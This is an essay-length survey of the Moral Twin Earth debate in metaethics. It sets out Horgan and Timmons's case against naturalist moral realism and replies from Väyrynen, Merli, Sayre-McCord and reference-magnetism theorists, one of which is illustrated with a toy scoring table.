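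Horgan and Timmons turned this objection against psychofunctionalists, who take the definitions of mental states from the complete scientific psychology of human beings. Martians might act on their beliefs and desires just as common sense would expect, but differ from us in the finer laws of their psychology, perhaps by forgetting things at a different rate. A psychofunctionalist must conclude that our word "belief" isn't true of them. Psychofunctionalism is therefore chauvinistic too, because it builds the details of human psychology into the meaning of "belief".

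Brink's account of moral properties has the same structure, because he defines goodness by the moral theory that people would reach in reflective equilibrium. Horgan and Timmons suppose, for the sake of argument, that all human beings would reach the same theory, although they say they don't believe it for a moment. They call this theory Tc and suppose that it is consequentialist. They then imagine Martians who have social institutions like ours and moral words that we can translate, but who would reach a deontological theory, Td, in reflective equilibrium. Intuitively, this scenario is coherent. Someone who combines Boyd's view with Brink's must say that it is impossible, because the Martians' moral words would refer to the properties that Td defines and ours to the ones that Tc defines, so we couldn't translate their moral words into ours.

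The Moral Twin Earth story starts with what regulates people's words, while this one starts with where reflection would lead. This leaves a naturalist some replies, which Horgan and Timmons try to block in footnotes. A naturalist could say that the properties Tc describes regulate moral talk on both planets, and that the Martians, however well they reflect, fail to discover what they are talking about. Horgan and Timmons rule this out by stipulating that the properties Tc defines do not regulate the Martians' use of moral words, and that the properties Td defines do not regulate ours. A naturalist could also say that some third property, which the Martians would never discover, regulates their "good". But that property would still differ from the one that, on this view, regulates our word, so the Martians would still be talking about something else.

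In another note, Horgan and Timmons address readers who don't share the intuition about Moral Twin Earth because they are so sure that moral terms refer to whatever property regulates their use. Horgan and Timmons think the Martians should trouble even these readers. If the readers admit that humans and Martians share moral concepts, they can keep their theory of reference by supposing that some other property regulates moral talk on both planets. But then even human beings who reflected as well as possible would not discover what "good" refers to. This would be a serious problem for Boyd, whose theory ties reference to a tendency towards the truth.

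The Martian story has a weakness that the original lacks. It includes the claim that we can translate the Martians' moral words, which a defender of Boyd and Brink will question. Horgan and Timmons have to rely on this claim seeming natural. They ask readers to picture humans and Martians learning each other's languages and living and trading together, and they are sure that the two groups would debate morality. I suspect most readers will agree, but Horgan and Timmons describe so little of what the Martians say that it is hard to know what those readers are agreeing to.

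Horgan and Timmons think that something similar may already be true on Earth. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam describes a colleague, Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare is morally wrong, including spending on public schools, and that private charity would have to help if poor families then let their children grow up illiterate. Putnam thought Nozick's premises about property were counter-intuitive and poorly supported, while Nozick thought Putnam was paternalistic and insensitive to individual rights. Both were clever, well informed and used to making their views consistent, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that more reflection would have brought them to agree. They find it more plausible that the two men had different moral standards, each fitting a different moral theory. If so, they argue, Boyd and Brink must say that the two meant different things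 by "wrong" and never disagreed about public schools.

This objection works better against Brink than against Boyd. Brink's later proposal ties reference to each person's own equilibrium, so two people in one department could refer to different things with the same word. For Boyd, regulation is a feature of a whole community's practice over time. Putnam and Nozick learned the word "wrong" from the same community and faced the same critics, so Boyd could say that at least one of them was mistaken, just as someone can be wrong about gold while still referring to it.

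### Full theories and platitudes

A naturalist could try to avoid chauvinism by defining moral words only by the platitudes that anyone who understands them accepts. This would be like the way common-sense functionalists define mental states, using only what everybody knows about beliefs and desires. They thereby avoid the mistake of psychofunctionalists, who used the whole of human psychology.

Horgan and Timmons think this leads to the opposite problem. Some moral platitudes are formal. For example, if an act is wrong, all things considered, then one ought not to do it, and if an act is right for one person, it is right for anyone similar in similar circumstances. Other platitudes have more content, such as that right acts contribute in some way to human flourishing or that they express equal concern and respect. But these don't settle what the surgeon should do. Ruth can say that killing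 one man to save five contributes most to human flourishing, and that counting each of the six equally shows equal concern. Otto can say that nobody flourishes in a hospital that kills its patients, and that killing a man for his organs fails to respect him. If the platitudes alone give "good" its meaning, then many properties fit them about equally well, and nothing determines which one the word refers to.

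A naturalist who builds a full moral theory into the meaning of "good" faces chauvinism, and one who builds in only platitudes faces indeterminacy. Horgan and Timmons press this dilemma on Peter Railton, who had tentatively suggested a functionalist account of "rational" that he thought might extend to other normative words. Railton starts with a "job description" for the word, which collects everything we accept about rationality, including how it guides action, its links to other notions and some clear examples. He turns this into a definition by much the same procedure that Horgan and Timmons apply to Brink's theory, but his terms are not rigid. David Lewis had treated "pain" the same way. On his account, it stands for whatever state plays a certain causal role, so the same concept could pick out one physical state in humans and another in Martians. One might hope that "good" could likewise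 pick out C on Earth and D on Mars.

Horgan and Timmons answer that it depends on what the job description includes. If ours includes Tc, then whatever "good" refers to has to fit Tc, whatever else varies, and the Martians' word has a different meaning because their description includes Td. If the description includes only platitudes, it is too thin to pick out anything, and they add that including more non-moral information doesn't help. One could also imagine a thin description that picked out C on Earth and D on Mars because the two populations differ. The two groups would then share a meaning, but "good" would refer to different things in the two places, as "the national president" does in different countries, and both groups could be right about the surgeon.

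The charge of indeterminacy is the weaker half of the dilemma. Horgan and Timmons show that platitudes leave some moral questions open, but to establish radical indeterminacy they would need to show that very few have answers. Platitudes and clear examples together may settle that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, even if they don't settle the surgeon's case. Boyd already accepts some vagueness in moral terms. Still, a naturalist realist will want the most disputed questions in ethics to have answers, and platitudes help least with those.

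Frank Jackson's version of functionalism is another target of the dilemma. Jackson and Pettit argue in *Moral Functionalism* that moral words get their meanings from their roles in a theory they call folk morality. On this view, an act is right if and only if it has the property that plays the "is morally right" role in that theory. McPherson describes three kinds of clause that make up the role. Input clauses include typical cases of wrongdoing, internal clauses connect moral words with one another, and output clauses specify how a moral judgement should motivate the person who makes it. Unlike Boyd, Jackson thinks this analysis gives the meaning of moral words. He explains Moore's open questions by arguing that the analysis is so complex that even a competent speaker may not see everything that follows from it.

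Because people's moral opinions currently conflict, Jackson refers to mature folk morality, the theory that people would arrive at after enough debate and criticism. *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009), by Horgan and Timmons, applies the Moral Twin Earth scenario to this view. If moral words play the same part in deliberation and criticism on both planets, but the properties that best fit the network on Earth differ slightly from those that best fit it on Moral Twin Earth, Jackson has to say that Ruth and Otto mean different things. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he had already allowed that groups of people who never converged on one mature morality would mean different things by their moral words. He expected convergence, but Horgan and Timmons object to what his view implies without it.

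By 2009 Horgan and Timmons regarded Moral Twin Earth as a recipe that works against almost any naturalist version of moral realism. Elliott and Isserow, who defend analytic naturalism against it in *Moral Kombat* (2024), explain why it generalizes so easily. Whatever local facts a naturalist says give moral words their meanings, we can imagine two communities that differ only in those facts. The theory then implies that their moral words mean different things, so they don't really disagree when they seem to. The recipe should fail against a theory on which no such difference between communities could change what their moral words refer to.

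### Moral beliefs that don't describe

Horgan and Timmons think that no naturalist realist is likely to steer between chauvinism and indeterminacy. In 1996 they wrote that "Shipwreck is probably inevitable". They recommend moral irrealism, on which moral words don't refer to properties at all. McPherson explains the appeal of this view. A shared role in deliberation and criticism seems to be enough to make people disagree, but it isn't enough to fix one property that their words refer to. If moral words don't need a referent, it isn't a problem that their role doesn't fix one. On this view, Ruth and Otto disagree because one of them is for the killing and the other is against it.

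In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) reads the argument as a defence of non-cognitivism and finds roughly the same argument in Simon Blackburn and Michael Smith. Horgan and Timmons went on to develop a more complicated view, which they called "cognitivist expressivism" in 2006. They agree with realists that moral judgements are beliefs and that people assert them, but they deny that these beliefs represent the world as being a certain way. To believe that the surgeon will spare the man is to be committed to its being the case that the surgeon spares him. To believe that the surgeon ought to spare him is to be committed to the same thing in a different way, which they call an ought-commitment. The belief doesn't attribute the further property of obligatoriness to the act.

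Any view of this kind has to explain why moral talk behaves so much like talk that describes the world, which Sayre-McCord calls its main difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* treats the Frege-Geach problem as one part of the difficulty. Consider this argument:

1. If killing the man is wrong, then paying someone to kill him is wrong.
2. Killing the man is wrong.
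3. So paying someone to kill him is wrong.

The argument is obviously valid, so "killing the man is wrong" must mean the same in both premises. But someone can assert the first premise without condemning the killing or having any opinion about it. If the meaning of "wrong" lay in the condemnation it expresses, the word would mean one thing in the second premise and something else, or nothing, in the first. Realists avoid this problem because they hold that "wrong" refers to the same property wherever it occurs.

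Negation is hard to explain for the same reason. Otto might not believe that the surgeon ought to kill the man, perhaps because he has never considered the matter. He might believe that the surgeon ought not to kill the man. Or he might believe that it is not the case that the surgeon ought to kill the man, because he thinks that killing and sparing him are both permissible. If believing that the surgeon ought to kill the man is being committed to the killing, then Otto lacks that commitment in the first case and is committed to the surgeon's not killing in the second. The third case has no obvious counterpart. Horgan and Timmons can add another type of commitment for such beliefs, defined by the inferences it supports, but they then need to explain, not just stipulate, why it conflicts with Ruth's commitment. Otto's original remark was also a negation, so until they can explain how such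 a belief conflicts with its opposite, they have not fully explained the disagreement on which their case against Boyd depends.

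## The defence of Boyd's theory by appeal to convergence

Some naturalists think that Boyd's theory does not need revising, because Horgan and Timmons left out its requirement that what people say with a word tends to become truer of the property that regulates the word. Väyrynen calls this requirement an epistemic condition on reference, and he argues that because Boyd's theory includes it, the theory was never open to the Moral Twin Earth objection.

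### If both planets went on reasoning

Väyrynen asks whether the people of Earth and Moral Twin Earth would converge in their uses of "good" if they went on arguing about what is good, with no luck, self-interest or other bias affecting the outcome.

If the two planets converge, Earth might settle on property D, Moral Twin Earth on property C, or both on a third property. Perhaps Ruth's descendants decide that no surgeon may kill a healthy man for his organs, Otto's decide that it is fine to lie to a murderer, and both planets end up with a morality that gives weight to results but limits what anyone may do to achieve them. On Boyd's theory, the likeliest explanation of such agreement is that one property had regulated "good" on both planets from the start. In that case, Ruth and Otto were talking about the same thing and had different theories of it, so they really disagreed, as Horgan and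 Timmons expect their readers to say. Väyrynen notes that Boyd treats past disputes over slavery in the same way, as disputes about a shared subject in which bias delayed agreement.

If the planets never converge, even without bias, Boyd's theory allows that "good" refers to different properties on each. This is supposed to be its mistake. Väyrynen replies that if moral realism is true, at most one of the two peoples can be on its way to the truth about moral goodness, so something must be holding the other back. But Horgan and Timmons's story makes the two peoples alike in every way that seems to matter:

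1. "Good" plays the same role in both practices.
2. Both peoples start with beliefs about what is good that are close enough to the truth to build on.
3. Both reason about it properly, by roughly equally reliable methods.

Väyrynen thinks two peoples alike in all these ways would get about equally close to the truth about goodness, and so would converge. If they don't converge, they must differ in at least one of these ways. He argues that, whichever it is, readers can no longer be confident that Ruth and Otto are using "good" for the same thing.

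The judgement that Ruth and Otto disagree depends heavily on the stipulation that "good" has the same normative role on both planets. If Otto's people used the word only to rate how well ceremonies were performed, nobody would take his remark about the surgeon to contradict Ruth's.

Suppose instead that the twins diverge because of their starting beliefs. C and D overlap a good deal, so the two peoples should begin by calling many of the same things good. To diverge, one of them must also have begun with so many false beliefs about goodness that careful reasoning leads it further astray. Väyrynen finds it unclear what he is being asked to imagine, and he doesn't trust anyone's intuitions about such a case. One people reasons as well as the other, from partly the same true beliefs, and goes steadily wrong without any bias or bad luck, yet it is supposed to be obvious that both are still talking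 about the same property.

The remaining possibility is that the twins' methods are unreliable. They might be reasoning in a way that doesn't suit the subject, in which case it is doubtful that they are discussing how to look after one another's well-being. Or they might be using a good method, such as reflective equilibrium, to investigate some other property, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness". It isn't clear to him in either case that they mean what we mean by "good".

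Väyrynen is convincing about the role of the word, but less so about beliefs and methods. Hare's cannibals start with terrible beliefs about what is good, and it is hard to see how they would reason their way from collecting scalps to being gentle. The missionary still seems to disagree with them. Väyrynen could attribute their errors to bias and expect them to improve eventually. But people who read Hare's story judge that there is a disagreement without knowing whether the cannibals will improve.

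### Improving only where the properties overlap

A journal referee suggested to Väyrynen that the peoples of both planets could satisfy Boyd's condition without converging. Suppose that kindness to animals has both C and D, but that at first neither people calls it good. Over the centuries both come to do so, and they correct other similar mistakes. What each people says becomes truer of both C and D. They improve in the same ways, so their practices are no less similar than before. Yet Ruth's descendants still approve of the surgeon and Otto's still condemn him. On Boyd's theory, their words could then refer to different properties, although Ruth and Otto still seem to disagree.

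Väyrynen answers that this is only another way of failing to converge. Something must prevent at least one of the two peoples from tracking goodness, even though both have contact with it and get many cases right. He can therefore ask again which of the similarities is missing.

Väyrynen also denies that the two peoples do equally well on the acts they agree about. Ruth's descendants think kindness to animals would not be good if it failed to maximize happiness, while Otto's think it would still be good as long as it conformed to the moral law. These are moral claims in their own right, like the claim that kicking dogs wouldn't be bad if it didn't hurt them. The two peoples can't both be right, so at least one of them is missing truths about goodness even where they give the same verdict. Väyrynen doesn't require a people to get closer to *every* truth about goodness. That would be too strict,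 since inquiry can make progress while many false beliefs survive.

He adds that it is most natural to see such differences as rival theories of one property. Horgan and Timmons could agree and use this against him. The two peoples will never settle their differences, and if it is still natural to see them as having rival theories of one property, then Boyd's theory wrongly allows that they are talking about two. In a footnote Väyrynen mentions Boyd's fallback, on which "good" partially denotes both properties. But if it did so on both planets, the surgeon's act would be good in one sense and not in the other, and neither Ruth nor Otto would be right.

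### Twins who know both properties

Väyrynen's point about starting beliefs depends on both peoples having plenty of contact with C and D, whereas Putnam's Twin Earth has no H2O. Stephen Laurence, Eric Margolis and Angus Dawson discussed this difference in 1999, changing Putnam's story so that Twin Earth has both H2O and XYZ, and H2O plays the same role there as here. Nobody would then say that the local word "water" refers to XYZ rather than H2O.

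Geirsson reports two more differences they draw between the stories. XYZ is fictional, whereas people on Earth actually defend both consequentialism and deontology. And the moral properties are functional, while Putnam's example doesn't involve functional properties. If these differences affect readers' reactions, Horgan and Timmons can't infer that "good" and "water" work differently just because readers react differently to the two stories.

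We can test part of this by making the water story more like the moral one. Suppose that the lakes of both planets contain both liquids, but people on Earth, including their chemists, have always reserved the word "water" for H2O, while people on Twin Earth have always reserved it for XYZ. When Oscar says that a glass contains water and his double denies it, they still seem to be talking past each other, although both have drunk both liquids. So contact with both properties can't be the whole reason why Ruth and Otto seem to disagree. Geirsson notes Michael Rubin's argument that none of the three differences significantly damages Horgan and Timmons's case.

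It may matter more that Earth has real consequentialists and deontologists, whom people are used to treating as opponents in one debate. Otto sounds like a Kantian, so readers may take him for a participant in that debate and forget that, in the story, he isn't one.

### Merli's doubts about the story

Merli argues that Horgan and Timmons have described too little of their example, and that it loses its intuitive force when someone fills in the rest. Horgan and Timmons need the two moral practices to differ enough to change what "good" refers to, but not so much that the twins no longer seem to be talking about the same subject as us.

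Merli doubts that a small difference in moral practice could be enough to change what moral terms refer to. Horgan and Timmons's concession about moral talk on Earth covers both people who thought that slavery was natural and people who died fighting it. If Boyd's theory can treat all of them as talking about the same thing, a slight departure from present-day practice shouldn't mean that people are talking about something else.

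A critic could imagine a long row of planets, each differing slightly from the next, with ours at one end. Somewhere along the row "right" stops referring to rightness, yet the planets on either side of that point are almost identical, and it seems absurd to say that their people mean different things. Merli admits this, but he thinks our intuitions weaken as the planets become less like ours, so that far along the row we may have no reaction, or none that counts for much.

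Two peoples who seem alike today could also end up with very different moral views, because small differences between them might turn out to matter a great deal. Merli would first want to hear how this happens when both start with much the same material and investigate it properly. He also considers the possibility that moral reflection can lead to only a few stable views. Shelly Kagan has argued that moralities which mix consequentialist and deontological elements are unstable, and Peter Singer starts with principles that seem innocent and derives conclusions that most people find bizarre. If accepting any consequentialist ideas makes it hard to avoid accepting more, then people with very different starting points, including Otto's descendants, may all become consequentialists.

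Many deontologists will reject this forecast, since they think reflection on what people owe one another leads away from consequentialism. The forecast also doesn't help with twins who never accept the consequentialist idea.

Merli has another argument for the case in which the two planets' moral views do not converge. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that people on Earth would become consequentialists after ideal reflection. These improved people would have considered Otto's theory and rejected it. Merli thinks that we should defer to them, because they are like us but have thought longer and better. He also thinks they would deny that the twins mean the same thing by "right" as they do. Ruth and Otto seem to us to share a subject partly because each of their theories captures something we still believe. We want the surgeon to save five people, but we are appalled at the thought of his killing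 someone to do it. Our improved descendants would no longer feel torn. If we take the stipulation seriously, Merli says, we should discard our intuition and accept their judgement.

Horgan and Timmons can't reply that the meaning of "right" changes as our descendants reflect. Their argument works only if the theory at the end of inquiry fixes what the word means now. Otherwise, two peoples who would end up with different theories could mean the same thing by it today.

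The weak point is Merli's claim about what the improved people would think. Singer is already a consequentialist and has rejected Kant's ethics, but he argues with Kantians rather than concluding that they are discussing something else. Merli could reply that Singer still hopes to persuade the Kantians, while our descendants would know that the twins can never be persuaded. Even so, a dispute that nobody can settle isn't obviously a verbal one. Ruth's descendants might think that Otto's are permanently mistaken.

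Merli acknowledges that his argument works only if the two final theories are very different. If they were almost the same, our improved descendants would probably agree with us that the twins mean the same thing by "right", but Boyd's theory might still assign the words different referents. Merli finds it implausible that two nearly identical theories could both survive ideal reflection, but admits he hasn't shown this. He suggests that if they could, we might conclude that our present word "right" is ambiguous between two senses, as some philosophers think it is between what is best in fact and what is best given the evidence.

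### Whether Horgan and Timmons can stipulate that the twins never converge

Väyrynen points out that Horgan and Timmons already stipulate that both peoples use the same reliable methods of moral inquiry, equally properly and thoroughly. Whether their story is coherent depends on what these methods are reliable about. Horgan and Timmons can say that each people's methods are reliable about the property that regulates its own word, so that both satisfy Boyd's condition. If the methods are instead reliable about one property, moral goodness, a realist can fairly object that two peoples with access to the same facts should not settle permanently on opposite answers.

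This is not obviously impossible. People who start from different judgements can reach different reflective equilibria, even if they are all consistent and well informed. Someone who readily feels guilty may keep the conviction that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, and revise her principles to fit it. Someone who mostly feels sympathy for the five may give up that conviction instead.

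A defender of Boyd can still complain that Horgan and Timmons say too little about the twins. The twins have bodies like ours, presumably need food, friendship and some control over their lives, and use "good" when they think about one another's well-being. If Boyd is right that human goods support one another, the twins should keep learning about these goods as they talk about what is "good", and it is hard to see how D alone could regulate the word. Horgan and Timmons can stipulate that it does, but the twins' slightly stronger guilt and slightly weaker sympathy may not be enough to bring this about. The complaint doesn't apply to their Martians, whose psychology can differ from ours much more. A naturalist who relies on convergence therefore needs to show that every possible people with a word like "good" would converge, and can't show this from facts about human needs.

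*moral twin earth* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, presents a dilemma for naturalists who appeal to convergence. They have to specify what kind of reflection makes people converge. If it is only a procedure, such as learning all the non-moral facts and removing inconsistencies, it is too weak, because there are surely several consistent moral views and people could reach any of them, depending on where they began. If it requires more, for example that people respond appropriately to what really matters, convergence may follow. But then the naturalist has to say which of the consistent views is the appropriate response, and has no basis for choosing, because nothing in the natural facts about the two planets makes one better placed than the other.

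The same difficulty affects Väyrynen's argument. He measures both peoples against moral goodness and concludes that one of them must have worse beliefs or worse methods. But on Boyd's theory, if C regulates Ruth's word, then "moral goodness" refers to C when she uses it. Her philosophers can truly say that Otto's people are unreliable about moral goodness, and Otto's philosophers, referring to D, can truly say the same about hers. Each people is unreliable only about the other's property. If we judge each by the property that regulates its own word, all three similarities can hold without the planets converging.

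Väyrynen can still say that it isn't clear whether Ruth and Otto are talking about the same thing when they are reasoning reliably towards different properties. But this is a reason for doubt only if reliability helps to determine reference, and Horgan and Timmons deny that it does for "good". So the argument begs the question against them when the planets diverge. It does show that Boyd's theory gives the right verdict whenever the planets converge, which is more than Horgan and Timmons allowed.

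Väyrynen gives some independent reasons for the epistemic condition. It helps to explain why the words scientists use support successful predictions, and it fits the idea that people with justified beliefs about a thing go wrong about it only through some kind of bad luck. He says he can't settle whether the condition is plausible. He also thinks the remaining question is about referential stability, that is, whether two words that play the same role must refer to the same thing, and that Hare had already raised it with his missionary example, before Moral Twin Earth.

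The appeal to convergence also creates a difficulty about moral disagreement among humans. Boyd wanted human traditions to share a subject even when no shared method could settle their disputes. But if the traditions would still disagree even without bias, Väyrynen's version of the theory allows them to refer to different properties, just as it does for the two planets. Schroeter (2013), in *Normative realism*, examined Boyd's account and ways to develop it, and concluded that realists have underestimated how hard it is to explain co-reference without convergence. A naturalist who thinks that people like Putnam and Nozick might never agree, however long they reflected, can't use convergence to explain why such people share a subject.

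### Disagreeing about what to do

In case these replies fail, Merli offers a third. Even if Ruth and Otto refer to different properties and have no *moral* disagreement, they still disagree about what to do. *Desacordo moral, negociações metalinguísticas e o Argumento da Terra Gêmea Moral* (Kavetski 2025) treats as central the passage where Merli compares morality with prudence and etiquette. Two people can agree that an act is morally required and that it would be bad for them, yet disagree about whether to do it, because one wants to do the right thing and the other wants to protect herself. They have to choose between these standards, and neither standard can settle the choice. In the same way, Ruth and Otto could learn that killing the man has C and lacks D, and still have to decide whether to be guided by C or by D.

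Merli borrows Allan Gibbard's phrase "the last ought before action" for the question that remains. He can't say that this "ought" refers to whatever natural property regulates its use, because Horgan and Timmons would then describe two planets where different properties regulate it. So he combines naturalist realism about moral judgements with expressivism about the last ought. When Ruth says that the surgeon ought, all things considered, to kill the man, she endorses the killing. Otto rejects it, and their attitudes conflict whatever "good" refers to.

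Kavetski objects that Merli relies on a shared meaning after all, since "ought" expresses endorsement for both speakers. He also argues that combining expressivism about this last "ought" with naturalism about morality is unstable. Naturalists often defend their view by pointing to expressivism's problems, such as those with conditionals and negation. If Merli's followers leave these problems unsolved, their account of the last "ought" has the same problems. If they solve them, they remove one of the main reasons for not being expressivists about morality as well. Rubin had raised a similar worry, and in *On Two Responses to Moral Twin Earth* (2013) he argues that Merli's reply doesn't give realists a satisfactory answer.

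Kavetski also doubts that moral judgements differ from judgements about what to do. People argue over whether parents ought to be allowed to enhance their children genetically, so he thinks that "This ought to be done, but ought it really to be done?" is as open as any moral question. He seems to confuse a hard question with one that is open in Moore's sense. People can be unsure whether to allow genetic enhancement, but someone who has concluded that it ought to be allowed, all things considered, has no further question about whether to allow it. Merli's distinction also fits how people talk. When someone puts self-interest before morality, we call her wicked or weak-willed, but we don't say she has misunderstood what prudence requires.

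But the distinction causes trouble for Merli's own reply. Suppose Ruth thinks that killing the man would be morally right, but she cares more about the hospital keeping its licence. So she decides that the surgeon ought, all things considered, to spare him. Otto reaches the same conclusion because he believes that the killing would be wrong. They now agree about what to do, so on Merli's account they have nothing left to disagree about. Yet if they discussed it, Otto would surely tell Ruth that she was mistaken about whether the killing would be right.

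## Realist theories on which the twins refer to the same property

Some realists agree with Horgan and Timmons that Ruth and Otto disagree, and they don't want that disagreement to depend on whether the two planets would ever settle their differences. They need a theory on which C can regulate Ruth's use of "good", and D can regulate Otto's, while both words refer to the same property.

### Kinds that matter to moral theory

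Sayre-McCord looks for such a theory by changing one part of the causal account. When people learn a word from samples, the samples alone don't settle which kind the word refers to, because each sample belongs to many kinds. The water in Oscar's glass, for example, is both H2O and drinkable. If scientists discovered that everything that has influenced our use of "water" is liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, we wouldn't conclude that "water" refers to whatever is liquid at that temperature, since olive oil would then be water. We use "water" for a kind that matters to natural science, and we let chemists tell us which kind that is.

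Sayre-McCord thinks "good" works in much the same way, except that we defer to moral theory instead of science. People revise their views about what is good when they change their minds about morality. Findings in psychology or economics affect those views only if people's moral outlook makes the findings relevant. So he proposes that if the things that regulate our use of "good" belong to a normatively significant kind, "good" refers to that kind. The best moral theory would identify these kinds, though we may never find that theory. Acts could all belong to one moral kind even if they had nothing in common that would interest a scientist.

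If he is right, we can't tell what the words refer to just by learning that C regulates Ruth's word and D regulates Otto's. We also need to know whether the acts that shaped the two words belong to the same moral kind. Because C and D overlap so much, both peoples probably learned to use "good" from many of the same acts, such as nursing the sick or returning a lost purse. If these acts are good according to the best moral theory, both peoples may have been responding to goodness while holding different theories of it.

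Sayre-McCord thinks we already treat people on Earth this way. Followers of John Rawls judge an institution's justice by whether it conforms to his two principles. Utilitarians judge it by the institution's effects on happiness, and egalitarians by how equally the institution distributes goods. We take them to have rival views about justice because we assume their different criteria developed in response to examples of the same thing.

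He also answers Horgan and Timmons's new version of the open question argument. He points out that a causal theory is a hypothesis about how a word comes to refer, and that a competent speaker may never have heard of it. So speakers can doubt that the property regulating "good" is goodness even if a causal theory of "good" is true.

But his own theory doesn't guarantee that the twins are talking about the same thing. He imagines a community in which "justice" guides action as it does here, but people apply the word only to whatever conforms to the existing social rules, and neither the rules nor what conforms to them is even approximately just. He thinks these people are talking about what society approves of, so although we would disagree with them about what should guide action, they wouldn't be contradicting us about justice. Similarly, he thinks hedonists should say that if something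 other than pleasure regulates "good" on Moral Twin Earth, the word means something different there, whatever its role. As some support, he offers his impression that people who reject this implication usually reject hedonism too.

This makes the verdict on Ruth and Otto depend on which moral theory is true. If consequentialism is true, goodness is C, and Otto's "good" no longer obviously refers to it. A consequentialist could reply that most of the acts that shaped Otto's word also had C, and that his people have misapplied it in the remaining cases. But readers of Horgan and Timmons's story judge that the twins disagree without first deciding whether consequentialism is true, and Sayre-McCord's theory doesn't explain why readers can do this.

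McPherson raises a dilemma similar to the one facing naturalists who appeal to convergence. If "moral theory" means the inquiry that moral philosophers actually carry out, different properties could regulate it on the two planets. If it means moral inquiry done *well*, a naturalist has to explain what "well" refers to, and Horgan and Timmons can imagine two planets whose inhabitants use that word differently.

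Sayre-McCord could accept the second option. He doesn't offer his account as a defence of naturalism, and he says that whether there is a defensible moral theory isn't a question about meaning. He could add that scientists also need standards for a good theory, and that this doesn't make the reference of "water" doubtful. This reply is less convincing because the two cases differ. Chemists on both planets would presumably arrive at the same chemistry, but Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the moral philosophers would not arrive at the same ethics. Anyone who thinks one of the two moral theories is nevertheless better has to explain what makes it better.

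### Properties that are easier to refer to

One explanation is that some properties are objectively privileged over others. David Lewis used this idea to answer a problem Putnam had raised about reference. If an interpretation of a language only has to make most of the speakers' firm beliefs true, far too many interpretations will qualify. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" illustrates this. In the version Eklund uses in *Normative Concepts*, something is grue if it is green and observed before the year 2100, or blue and not so observed. Every emerald that anyone has called "green" so far has also been grue. But grue things need not resemble one another as green things do, so greenness seems a better candidate for what people are talking about.

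Reference magnetism is the view that metaphysically privileged properties are easier to refer to. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams describes the version that most philosophers attribute to Lewis, though Williams doubts that Lewis held it. On this version, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances fitting what speakers say with assigning "eligible" properties to their words. A property is more eligible the closer it is to the most basic properties.

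Mark van Roojen's "Knowing Enough to Disagree" (2006) applies magnetism to Moral Twin Earth. As McPherson explains the proposal, if there is only one magnet in the neighbourhood of C and D, then "right" refers to it on both planets, even though other factors would have favoured C on one planet and D on the other. The twins can therefore disagree while knowing very little. Their use of the word must come close enough to the magnet, but they don't have to know which property it is or that there is one, just as Oscar could talk about water in 1750 without knowing any chemistry.

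Billy Dunaway and McPherson developed this into a fuller theory in 2016. They begin with semantic stability, which a word has if its referent stays the same when speakers' beliefs, habits and surroundings change. "Water" is fairly unstable, since replacing H2O with XYZ is enough to change its referent, whereas "right" seems very stable. Dunaway and McPherson think realists should explain both facts with one theory, and magnetism seems able to do this. H2O and XYZ are presumably about equally eligible, so a small difference in how speakers are connected to them decides which one "water" refers to. If rightness is much more eligible than any property like it, small differences of this kind won't change what "right" refers to.

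The explanation requires strong metaphysical assumptions. Lewis seems to have measured a property's eligibility by how directly it could be defined in terms of the basic properties of physics. Most moral properties would have low eligibility by that measure, because a definition of moral rightness in terms of particles would be enormously long. Williams reports that Dunaway and McPherson drop this measure and instead count the basic properties of any serious science as maximally eligible, and that they think moral theory qualifies. A magnetist of this kind needs moral properties to be part of the basic structure of reality, whereas Boyd needs only a cluster of human goods that support one another.

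A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how the twins could refer to the same property on such a theory. Let G be a third property, for example conforming to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each property has an eligibility score, which is the same on both planets, and a score on each planet for how well it fits the use of "good" there. Its total on each planet is the sum of the two.

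| | C | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fit with use on Earth | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Fit with use on Moral Twin Earth | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| **Total on Earth** | 11 | 8 | **13** |
| **Total on Moral Twin Earth** | 8 | 11 | **13** |

If fit alone mattered, Ruth's word would refer to C and Otto's to D. Once eligibility counts, both words refer to G. On Earth, G beats C because its lead in eligibility is greater than C's lead in fit:

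6 − 2 = 4, which is more than 9 − 7 = 2

Suppose G forbids the surgeon to kill the healthy man. Then Ruth's claim that killing him would be good is false and Otto's denial is true, in a sense of "good" they share. In other cases Ruth may be right and Otto wrong, or both may be wrong.

The result depends on the numbers, and nobody knows how to measure them or how many points of fit a point of eligibility is worth. If G's eligibility were 3 instead of 6, its total would be 10 on each planet, and the twins' words would refer to C and D. A weak magnet therefore gives two communities the same referent only if they already speak in similar ways. If G's eligibility were 20, it would win by 21 points to 11 even if its fit with both practices were only 1. Ruth and Otto would then be talking about a property that neither people's practice follows, and almost everything that anyone said about goodness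 could be false. A magnet that strong can make ethics about something that nobody has ever cared about.

A magnetist can avoid the second result by requiring a minimum fit between a word's use and its referent. This is reasonable, but Horgan and Timmons could then describe a people whose use of "good" falls just below the minimum and ask whether we would stop disagreeing with them. A magnetist could also accept that a whole people might be wrong about almost everything. Boyd can't accept this, because on his theory what people say with a word must tend to become truer of its referent.

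Williams thinks that magnetism fails even if moral properties get a generous eligibility score, because other properties are eligible too. He imagines a community of egoists who think that the right action for anyone is the one that best serves that person's own interests. They use "wrong" as we do, to criticize and blame, but they apply it to people who neglect their own interests. Self-interest may well be a basic property in economics, psychology or the theory of prudence, which would make it as eligible as moral rightness. Since it also fits the egoists' use much better, magnetism would then imply that their "right" refers to self-interest. On the toy numbers, if self-interest and G both score 6 for eligibility, and score 9 and 4 for fit with the egoists' use, their totals are 15 and 10. Yet the egoists seem to have false beliefs about morality, not true beliefs about self-interest.

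Laura and François Schroeter had raised a related worry, which Williams quotes. If conventional morality, the satisfaction of preferences, human flourishing and conformity to Kant's moral law are all basic divisions in nature, then being basic doesn't make any of them a better candidate referent than the others. Dunaway and McPherson could deny that conventional morality, for instance, is a basic property of any serious science. Williams grants this but doubts that any criterion would include the moral properties and exclude every other property that a community might mistake for them.

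A magnetist could answer that a property's eligibility depends on the subject under discussion, so that self-interest is a magnet in economics but not in ethics. This would answer the egoist case only if something made the egoists count as doing ethics, and the obvious candidate is the normative role of their words.

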